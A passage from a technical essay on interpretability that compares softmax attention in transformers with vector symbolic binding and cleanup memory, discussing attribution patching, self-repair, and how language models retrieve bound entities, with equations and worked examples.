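Kernel smoothing, a standard method in statistics, involves no memory of clean patterns at all. To estimate a quantity at a new point, it averages the values observed at nearby points, with weights that fall off with distance. Attention does the same if all the keys have equal length. Since $q\cdot k = \tfrac12(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - \lVert q-k\rVert^2)$, the terms for the lengths cancel in softmax, and

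$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\beta\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2}}.$$

These are the weights of a smoother with a Gaussian kernel of width $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. At an inverse temperature of $\beta = 10$, the width is 0.32, while perpendicular unit keys are 1.41 apart. On this reading, a broad average is the intended result rather than a failed retrieval, and it is a good result if similar keys have similar values. They do in tasks such as predicting a smooth function from examples, but not when roles and fillers are random. The average of red and circle isn't an estimate of anything, so a smoother is useful there only if it is narrow enough to act as a lookup.

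A third alternative explains why a single step can be the right number. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) trains a small transformer to recover the clean version of a noisy vector, given a set of clean vectors from the same source. If all the clean vectors have the same length and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, softmax attention with an inverse temperature of $1/\sigma^2$ approaches the estimate with the lowest expected squared error as the number of clean examples grows. Attention should therefore spread its weight more evenly when the vector is noisier.

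A one-dimensional case shows why this estimate differs from retrieval. The clean value is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the noise has a variance of 1. After an observation of 0.3, the probability of +1 is 65%, and softmax returns the probability-weighted average, 0.29, with an expected squared error of 0.92. Cleaning to the nearest item gives +1, with an expected squared error of 1.42. Repeating the softmax update gradually moves the estimate to 0, whatever the observation, and the expected squared error rises to 1. Smart and colleagues found the same effect in two dimensions, where iteration could move the estimate to a distant minimum that no longer depended on the query.

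The models were trained on 16-element vectors, with 500 clean examples in each prompt. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, and the error was close to the theoretical minimum. For vectors in eight clusters, the learned inverse temperature was 5.1. The idealised formula gives 10, but it ignores the spread within each cluster. When the clean vectors filled a random subspace, the best estimate was linear in the query, and the learned inverse temperature was small enough (0.19) to make softmax almost linear.

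In these tasks the clean examples serve as both keys and values, so the experiments don't cover a head that stores fillers under roles. But Smart and colleagues note that Trockman and Kolter (2023) found heads in trained transformers whose combined matrices resemble multiples of the identity. Denoising is a plausible explanation of what these heads do. Whether denoising counts as cleanup depends on how the output is used. An estimate of 0.29 minimises the squared error, but a system that computes with symbols needs +1 or −1.

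### Where else a transformer might clean up contents

If the head doesn't clean the value, the feed-forward layer after it could. That layer's weights are the same for every text, so they could hold a fixed codebook. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* interprets feed-forward layers as long-term memory. It cites an experiment in which researchers replaced these layers with extra keys and values, learned in training and independent of the text, and the model performed equally well. Ramsauer and colleagues likewise propose a Hopfield layer with learned patterns as a substitute for an ordinary fully connected layer.

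A standard feed-forward layer usually lacks the competition that lets softmax select one item, because its units respond independently. It also adds its result to the token's running vector instead of replacing the vector. To turn $0.8\,\text{red} + 0.6\,n$ into exactly red, it would have to subtract $n$, which differs every time. But it can get close by adding a large clean copy of red. Adding five times red gives $5.8\,\text{red} + 0.6\,n$, which has a cosine of 0.995 with red, and the next layer normalisation brings the vector back to its usual length. A feed-forward layer could clean up a vector this way if it recognises red in the noisy input. The block that replaced a correct count with a wrong one in Venkatesh's experiments shows that these layers can override content.

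The output step is closer in form to a cleanup memory. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax and chooses a token. The token's clean input vector then enters the network at the next position. If the model always takes the most likely token and uses the same matrix for input and output, as some models do, these steps amount to $M^{\top}\,\text{hardmax}(Mp)$ with the vocabulary as the codebook, leaving aside normalisation and position information. Dhayalkar's comparison assigns approximate unbinding to attention and probes, and mentions similarity-based decoders as tools for analysis, but doesn't treat the output step as a cleanup memory.

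The output step cleans up only single tokens, once per token, after all the layers. Its input is a prediction of the next token, not a noisy copy of a stored filler. If the model is about to write "The colour is red", the first token it chooses is "The", not "red". Still, when a model writes an intermediate result and reads it back, choosing the right token removes the error in the final vector. Within a single pass through the layers, no comparable step forces a vector back to a known item.

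### When the reading is accurate

A softmax head acts as a cleanup memory for contents if its query is a noisy version of an item and its keys and values both represent the clean items. The correct item's score must also exceed the others by a large enough margin for the number of competitors. A transformer could meet these conditions with two heads in successive layers. Suppose a prompt lists the permitted answers (red, blue and green) and then describes an object. The first head retrieves a noisy value for the object's colour. The second head uses that value as a query, finds the listed word it most resembles and returns the clean version. Unbinding, or its substitute, then comes before cleanup, as in HRR.

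If keys and values differ, softmax attention can be read as a cleanup memory only for the address, meaning the match between query and keys. On this reading, small errors in the query should barely affect the output once one key dominates, but errors should grow when two keys are similar. The reading gives no reason to expect a corrupted value to come out clean. Heads that spread their weight over much of the text are better described as smoothing if they average observations, or as denoising if they estimate a clean version of their own query.

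## Attribution and ablation: what each token contributes

In a vector symbolic read, each stored pair adds the same term to the answer whatever else the memory holds. If attention worked this way, an analyst could divide a head's output into contributions from each token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained models compute their answers, often divide it this way. The division is exact as long as the attention weights don't change.

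### The frozen attention pattern

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split a head into two parts. The query and key matrices produce the attention weights, which together form the attention pattern. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head copies from a token once that token has a weight. If $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ when it enters the layer, the head adds

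$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_O W_V\, x_i$$

to the running vector of the current token. Fix the weights at the values they took on a particular text, and $h$ becomes linear in the vectors $x_i$. Each token then contributes one term, which none of the other tokens affects. The heads of a layer add up exactly too. For small models without feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues use this to expand the whole computation into a sum of paths from input tokens to predicted tokens.

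But $x_i$ also produces the key, so replacing one token changes every weight, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a side note. A frozen attention pattern accurately shows what the head copied from each token in one text, but not why the tokens had those weights or what the output would be if one of them were missing.

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on the way to an output, where a feature is a direction in the model's vectors that stands for a recognisable property. The original graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they did not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*,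 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that this amounts to saying the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", and that for many prompts the missing information made the graphs useless.

### Three measures of one token's effect

Let $o$ be a head's output and $o_{-j}$ the output after deleting item $j$ and renormalising. Since $o = \alpha_j v_j + (1-\alpha_j)\,o_{-j}$, three common measures of the item's effect are

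$$\text{weighted value: } \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \text{deletion: } o - o_{-j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o_{-j}),$$

$$\text{gradient: } \frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)\,(v_j - o_{-j}).$$

In linear attention without a denominator, the weight is the raw score. The first two measures both equal $s_j v_j$, as does the gradient multiplied by the score, so an analyst could use any of the three.

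In a softmax head, these measures differ. Deletion compares the item's value with what the head would return without it, and the gradient multiplies that difference by a further factor of $1-\alpha_j$. The table applies the measures to the first of two stored items. Red and circle are perpendicular unit vectors, and each entry is a dot product with red.

| Stored values | Scores | Weighted value | Deletion | Gradient |
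|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, circle | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red, circle | 10, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| Red, red | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, twice red | 0, 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

In the second row, the softmax is saturated, with the weight so close to 1 that small changes in the score hardly move it. The gradient is therefore almost zero, even though deleting the item removes red completely. In the third row, deletion has no effect because the other item supplies the same value. In the last row, the first item contributes half of the red by weighted value, but deleting it makes the output redder because its weight goes to an item with twice as much red.

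The gradients of the output with respect to each item's score also sum to zero, since raising every score by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Unlike the weighted values, which add up to the output, these gradients can't divide it into shares.

### Attribution patching and saturated softmax

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter for an answer. They run the model on one prompt, replace a single internal vector with the corresponding one from a second prompt, and measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every vector. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

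Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the two vectors by the gradient of the output, and one backward pass provides the gradient for every vector. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the output changes linearly between the two vectors.

That assumption fails when the softmax is saturated. Suppose a patch lowers red's score from 10 to 0 in the second row of the table. The amount of red in the output falls from 1.00 to 0.50, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.0005, about a thousand times too small. An analyst who ranked components by this estimate would discard a component that matters.

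Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this kind of error in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they compared a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. They patched each query, key, value and head output separately to measure its true effect, then compared the true ranking with the estimated one. In the 12-billion-parameter model, attribution patching ranked many important vectors very low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these vectors substantially changed an attention weight, which is the pattern saturation would produce.

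Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and applies the linear estimate only to the rest of the network. In the example, the patch changes the two weights by −0.5 and +0.5, and the gradients with respect to those weights are 1 and 0, so the estimate is exactly −0.5. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. On the Barcelona prompt, the correction accounted for most of the improvement.

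A second correction is for components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the total look negligible. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time. They caution that they used few prompts and one family of models, and they assessed rankings, not the size of the estimated effects.

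*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearity in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. Across three families of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

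They count the softmax correction among the local fixes, but the local comparison they spell out concerns the activation functions of feed-forward neurons. For a patched query, the head's own softmax is part of the rest of the network, so their result doesn't show that an analyst can skip recomputing that softmax.

Zhang and Wang's method adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. It also computes a reliability score by dividing the size of that term by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 or above means that the estimate may be badly wrong. For the saturated example, the score is 5. Adding the second-order term barely helps there, raising the predicted fall from 0.0005 to only 0.003, when the true fall is 0.50. Splitting the patch into five steps, with a second-order estimate at each, gives 0.45. Zhang and Wang report that on Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced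 the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

### Self-repair inside a head

Deletion reveals an important item that saturation hides from the gradient, but deleting items one at a time can miss their importance when several carry the same value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and give the example of a head with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values of (1, 1, 0). Deleting either of the first two items leaves the output at 1 because its weight shifts to the other. Deleting both reduces the output to 0. The separate effects therefore add up to 0 while the joint effect is 1, whereas in a linear memory the sum of the separate effects would equal the joint effect.

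The gradient fails here for the same reason. If $g_k$ is the effect on the model's final output of a small increase in weight $k$ alone, the gradient for score $j$ is

$$\alpha_j \sum_{k\neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Raising one score takes weight from the others, so if all the items with substantial weight have the same effect on the output, the gains and losses cancel.

To look for such cases in trained models, Edin and colleagues took the most important 1% of attention weights, kept those from heads with at least two weights above 0.01, and checked whether the values with substantial weight had nearly equal effects on the output. Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

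The experiment confirms that the effect occurs in real models, but the counts depend on thresholds chosen to give a countable set of examples. The cases were also selected to meet the condition under which the theory predicts self-repair, so the experiment doesn't measure how often self-repair would mislead an analyst who picks a token at random.

To fix this, they recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which spreads the weight over more items and keeps the gradient from vanishing. They also hold the scale factor of layer normalisation constant and halve gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. On a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the combination averaged 2.13 on one measure of faithfulness, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other methods that covered every task. On a second measure,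 it did about as well as the closest competing method.

The softmax change seems to matter least of the three. In a related task, identifying the important input words, removing it usually made little difference. For Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a faithfulness score of 0.69 fell to 0.68 without the softmax change, to 0.45 without the halving and to 0.36 without the constant scale factor. The normalisation after the head may therefore distort attributions more than the normalisation inside it.

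### Self-repair after the head

Interpretability researchers had already used the term "self-repair" for a different effect. When they remove a head's entire output, later parts of the model can compensate, though the head's own softmax can't. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect in several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They start from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token (the token's score before the final softmax). If the direct effect is 0.5, but replacing the head's output with one from an unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

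Testing Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, they found many heads with some repair, even in the last layer, where no attention or feed-forward layer follows. The only thing left to cause it there is the final layer normalisation, which divides the running vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so the division by the new factor $S'$ enlarges everything that remains:

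$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

A 2% change is enough to matter. If the logit was 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 14.5. Normalisation then scales this up by 2%, adding back 0.29, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, replacing its output with one from another text shortened the vector in 91% of cases, and replacing it with zeros shortened the vector in all cases.

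Feed-forward layers cause repair in a different way. Some neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output, and they stop when that output is removed. A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined, though the active neurons varied between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure an indication rather than a precise measurement. Elsewhere in the paper they give about the same number as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. The amount varies widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improves the prediction.

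Later heads can also compensate, and softmax is again involved, because a change in the running vector changes their queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues saw this when they altered features in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. To change the prediction, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads start attending to it, but they left a detailed study for later.

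### Scores as sums of feature pairs

Vector symbolic algebra also predicts that a cue made by adding several roles retrieves all their fillers. Queries in trained models are bundles of this kind, as their scores show. Write the query token's vector as a sum of features $f_a$ and the key token's vector as a sum of features $g_b$. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b f_a^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, g_b.$$

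Each term pairs one feature of the query token with one feature of the key token. The terms add up exactly to the score if they include terms for a bias and for the part of each vector that the features don't explain. With rotary encoding, $W_{QK}$ also depends on the distance between the tokens.

Kamath and colleagues find the features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few directions. For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads searched both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key of "Sally", in those heads only, made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

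In a variant, "Aunt Mary Sue", two query-key feature pairs contributed independently. The feature for "Mary" in the query matched a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle feature matched its counterpart. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, were weak. The model answered "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), but suppressing the features for "opposite" in the query moved it towards synonyms such as "faible". For multiple-choice questions, the heads tended to attend to answers that carried a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the context called for a choice.

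These interventions are good evidence that the pairs have causal effects on attention, but they don't show that a bundled query retrieves a bundle. The scores add, but softmax favours a token that matches both features over tokens that match one each. In the "Mary Sue" prompt, both pairs favour the same kind of token, as selecting a conjunction requires.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition explains scores but not the competition between positions. To see how much this can matter, suppose two feature pairs each add 3 to the score of "Sally", and every competing token scores 0.

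| Competing tokens | Weight with both pairs | With one pair | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

With five competitors, removing either pair lowers the weight by 0.19, which suggests that neither is very important, but removing both lowers it by 0.82. With 200 competitors, removing either lowers the weight by 0.58, so the two individual reductions add up to more than the entire weight. Each pair contributes 3 to the score in every case.

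Newer methods focus more on finding the features behind attention scores than on how tokens compete in the softmax. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional features that one part of a model writes into a token and a later head uses to direct its attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components, attributes the scores to them, and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for the model Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention. Even a complete account of the scores would leave the effect of the softmax to be worked out.

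### Measuring without additive contributions

The right measure depends on the question. The weighted value describes what a head copied from a token in a given text. To measure the effect of removing the token, the analyst has to recompute the softmax. Reporting both figures helps, because the difference between them is the effect of renormalisation. By the deletion formula, this difference is $-\alpha_j\, o_{-j}$, so it is largest when the deleted token had a high weight and the remaining tokens have a strong combined effect.

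Tokens that carry similar values are worth deleting together as well as separately. As Edin and colleagues point out, the joint figure is right only if the intervention would affect all their scores at once. Deleting every mention of a name would do so, but correcting one misspelled mention might not.

An ablation also sets off changes elsewhere in the model, and holding them fixed one at a time shows how much each contributes.

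| Change after an ablation | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Weight moves to other tokens in the same head | Keep the head's original weights |
| Later heads attend to different tokens | Freeze their attention patterns |
| Feed-forward neurons stop cancelling the missing output | Freeze those neurons' outputs |
| Layer normalisation enlarges what remains | Freeze its scale factor |

Rushing and Nanda also advise against replacing an output with zeros, because this changes the length of the running vector the most and can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Substituting an output from another text is usually safer.

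To explain why a head preferred one token to another, the analyst can compare their scores instead of their weights. Softmax preserves differences in score as ratios of weights:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = s_i - s_j.$$

Feature pairs therefore contribute additively to the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' weights, though not to the weights themselves. In the "Sally" calculation, removing one pair divides the ratio of Sally's weight to any competitor's by $e^3$, or about 20, whether there are five competitors or 200. A pair that adds the same amount to both tokens' scores cancels, so a large term in one token's score may have no effect on the ratio.

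When there are too many components to test individually, attribution patching with a recomputed softmax can narrow the list. Patching the leading candidates directly then removes false positives, but it can't recover components that the first step missed. To check for missed components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining ones and use the results to put an upper limit on the largest effect still undetected.

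## How language models retrieve bound entities

Given "Ann lives in Rome. Bo lives in Oslo", a language model has to keep the two pairs apart, the problem that vector symbolic binding solves. If the model stored the pairs as an HRR memory does, a single vector should be able to hold several pairs, and exchanging two role vectors should exchange the answers. Wrong answers should come from random crosstalk, so they should fall equally on all the other pairs and become steadily more common as the list grows.

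### Binding identifiers

The exchange works. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", with a matching one about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a tag, called a binding identifier, by simple addition. If $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ are the vectors for an entity and an attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for pair $k$, the model stores

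$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the attribute with the tag that corresponds to hers.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, scored against the original text and adjusted for the model's general preference for some answers.

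| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher. The tags also carry over between tasks. In a test with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for that task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. But one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

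In vector symbolic terms, adding a tag is bundling, not binding. Put two tagged countries into one vector, and the sum

$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$$

is the same whichever country has which tag. This is the problem of the red circle and the blue triangle again. The tags work because each country keeps its own row in the cache, where a head can compare a query with one key at a time. Feng and Steinhardt themselves suggest that attention scores may do the comparing.

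Their results don't show how a head combines the rows, because softmax and linear attention both give the largest weight to the row with the highest score, and accuracy records only which answer ranks first. In a second experiment, on LLaMA 13B, they varied one pair's tags while holding the other's fixed. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the tags nearly coincided and was consistently high when they were far apart. This doesn't show how the rows are combined either, since similar tags produce similar scores with both kinds of attention.

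### Pointers instead of inverses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues describe how a head could use such tags in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). The model stores one copy of a tag, the address, next to information it will need later, and another copy, the pointer, at the token that will need that information. When a query built from the pointer matches a key built from the address, the head copies the information to that token. Here the tags record order, such as whether a character is the first or second in the story. The pointer is a cue and the address is a role, but the head finds the information by matching the two copies of the tag, without inverting a binding.

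Models can retrieve a bound entity by order alone when a list has two or three pairs, but not when it is long. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer identifies a group by its place in the list, a lexical pointer identifies it by the entity in the question, and a reflexive pointer leads directly to the answer token.

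To separate the three, they copied the vector at the last token of one prompt into another, just before the model retrieves the answer. Suppose that in the original prompt Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The vector from the second prompt could carry a pointer to the second group, to Ann or to pie. In the original prompt, the pointer to the second group leads to jam, the one to Ann leads to ale, and the one to pie leads to pie, so the answer shows which pointer the model used.

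A further test showed that the reflexive pointer isn't the answer. Patching from a second prompt whose answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt, didn't make the model answer "cod". The same patch one layer later, after retrieval, did. An HRR read would already have returned a noisy version of cod, recognisable whatever the original prompt contained.

The reflexive pointer exists because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for tea can include information about Tim, but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first retrieves a pointer to Tim from the earlier "tea" and then follows it. Blocking the first step in a small Gemma model cut accuracy to 6%. For a question that the lexical pointer could answer, accuracy was still 90% when the query word could not attend to any entity in the list. HRR needs no second mechanism, because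 the same memory works in both directions.

### Where the errors fall

In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the answers that none of the pointers explained clustered around the positional pointer's target and became rarer with distance from it. If errors were spread evenly over the other 19 groups, only 2 in 19 would fall on a group right next to the target.

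As lists grew from 3 groups to 20, the positional pointer became less reliable in the middle of the list but stayed effective at both ends. Random crosstalk would instead affect every position equally.

These answers come from experiments that made the pointers conflict, so they don't measure how often models make such mistakes on their own. Errors on neighbours don't favour softmax over HRR, because Plate's memory also gave high scores to people whose vectors shared features with the right answer. A linear read would confuse neighbouring groups if the model marked them with similar vectors. The models apparently do this, since a linear classifier had increasing trouble telling the middle groups apart as the list grew. The evidence therefore rules out the independent random roles assumed in the crosstalk curve, but a linear read of similar roles remains possible.

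*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes similar confusions in agents that send emails and manage calendars. The agents always called the right tool but sometimes emailed the wrong Alex or moved an internal "launch-sync" event instead of the launch. The tasks contained these near matches by design, so the results can't show whether dissimilar entities cause fewer errors.

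How the pointers combine is more informative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues predict the logit of the answer in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R],$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which the three pointers lead, and a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve whose width depends on the position, and the other two terms are spikes with weights that depend on theirs.

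They fitted this model to Gemma 2 2B, using 70% of 8,000 averaged answer distributions. Its predictions scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Replacing the bell curve with a spike lowered the score to 0.85, and a positional spike alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming all answers were equally likely (0.50).

The pointers' contributions add before a softmax, so their effects on the probabilities multiply. Suppose a list has 20 groups with equal logits, and each of two pointers adds 3 to the logit of one group. If both pointers lead to the same group, its probability is 95%. Averaging the probabilities from two separate reads, as a linear combination would, gives only 51%. We would therefore expect the close fit if pointers combined as softmax cues do.

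But $Y_i$ is a logit at the output of the whole network, so the multiplication could come from the final softmax over the vocabulary rather than from a softmax inside an attention head. The pointers also don't combine purely by addition. A lexical pointer had more effect when it led to a group near the positional pointer's group, and less when it led to one near the reflexive pointer's group.

### Can one vector hold two records?

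Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether one vector can hold several entities. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters with different traits, then trained a probe on the model's vectors at the ends of sentences. The probe recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy, so one vector carries information about both. The probe used almost unrelated directions for the two (its weights for them had a correlation of 0.11), as one would expect if the model bound each trait to a role for "current" or "previous".

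The similarities between traits fit this reading less well. Binding to a unitary role preserves dot products, so if the vectors for "brave" and "honest" are similar when both are current traits, they should be equally similar when both are previous traits. In the probe's weights, the correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.34. This is evidence against a single fixed rotation, but it isn't decisive, because a probe's weights also depend on what else the vectors contain.

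The model makes limited use of the second record, the copy on the next character's tokens. When Bogdan and Lindsey changed the vectors at a character's own tokens, the model changed its answer about who was tall. Changing the copy had practically no effect on that answer, although a probe could read the trait there. The copy did influence answers to "Who came after Alice?" and helped the model detect conflicting traits in neighbouring characters. In an HRR memory, by contrast, any role can serve as a cue for any stored pair.

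They then tried sentences that put pressure on a model to store two pairs at one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." An HRR system could attach this sum to food:

$$\text{prepares} \circledast \text{Alice} + \text{consumes} \circledast \text{Bob}.$$

On 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open-weight models were often wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the difficult version, so the limitation doesn't apply to all transformers. These two models may bind both pairs within one vector or spread the computation over several tokens, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

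*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports weak separation between records in a different task. Two entities each had a real colour and a colour in a painting. At one entity's token, a probe read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model rereads a pair from its source when a question requires it. A cache works this way, whereas an HRR memory would carry the pairs forward in a single vector.

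Some errors occur even though retrieval has at least partly worked. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) listed eight entities with an obligation each, added 64 random tokens and asked about one entity. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe still recovered the correct obligation about 32% of the time across 14 models, compared with 12.5% by chance. The probe read the vector at the end of the question, in a layer between 49% and 92% of the way through the network. Its answer tended to change when only the entity in the question changed, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present.

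Random crosstalk in a final read wouldn't leave such a trace. If noise points equally in all directions and the known fillers have equal lengths, comparing the vector with each filler is already the best way to decode it, so a probe applied to the same vector couldn't systematically correct the failures. In these models, though, later layers could still lose or override the information. Pushing the vector towards the probe's answer raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average, while a random push of the same size repaired far fewer failures. Competition between keys therefore can't fully explain binding errors either.

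### Vector symbolic tools applied to trained models

Two studies apply vector symbolic methods directly to language models, but neither tests retrieval by softmax attention. Knittel and colleagues looked for bundles in the weights of GPT-2 small. For each neuron in the first feed-forward layer, they added up vectors, mostly token vectors, that resembled its input weights. For example, one neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with a sum of vectors for mostly male first names. The similarity was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons in that layer, and at least 0.3 for 30% to 50% of neurons in the middle layers.

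These figures need a comparison with random weights, which Knittel and colleagues don't report. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 token vectors of 768 elements. If these pointed in random directions, the sum of the 40 that best matched an arbitrary vector would have a cosine of about 0.6 with that vector. Real token vectors aren't random, and Knittel and colleagues searched fewer candidates, so the right baseline could be lower. The readable groups of words are better evidence than the cosines alone.

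They define binding as multiplication by a fixed matrix, which includes HRR binding because circular convolution with a fixed role is also a matrix multiplication. But the matrices they examine are learned weights, and a role that first appears in the prompt has no such matrix. They describe softmax as a threshold that moves with the highest score, but don't test what it does to added cues or added memories. They also dismiss the query and key biases as constants in the score, but only the key bias cancels in softmax. The query bias raises the head's scores for some tokens regardless of the query.

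The other study builds a vector symbolic representation outside the model. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, assigned random vectors of 4,096 +1s and −1s to 2,996 concepts. For a prompt such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", they constructed the target

$$\text{sign}(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso}),$$

where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. They then trained a neural network to produce this target from the language model's compressed internal vectors. Multiplying the result by Mexico gives a noisy version of peso.

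The unbinding in this method is reliable by construction. If the trained network reproduces the target perfectly, peso has a cosine of about 0.5 or more with the unbound result, while unrelated concepts have cosines around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on how well the network translates the model's vectors. Success shows that the model's vectors contain the concepts, but the network could have computed the product entirely on its own. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their one-way translation can't establish causes, and they experimented separately with a two-way version that steers the model's text.

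Both studies are about linear structure or decodable information in the residual stream, and softmax breaks neither. A head can add a bundle of nearly orthogonal features to a token's vector even if the bundle's weights come from a softmax, where raising one weight lowers the others.

### Testing the read itself

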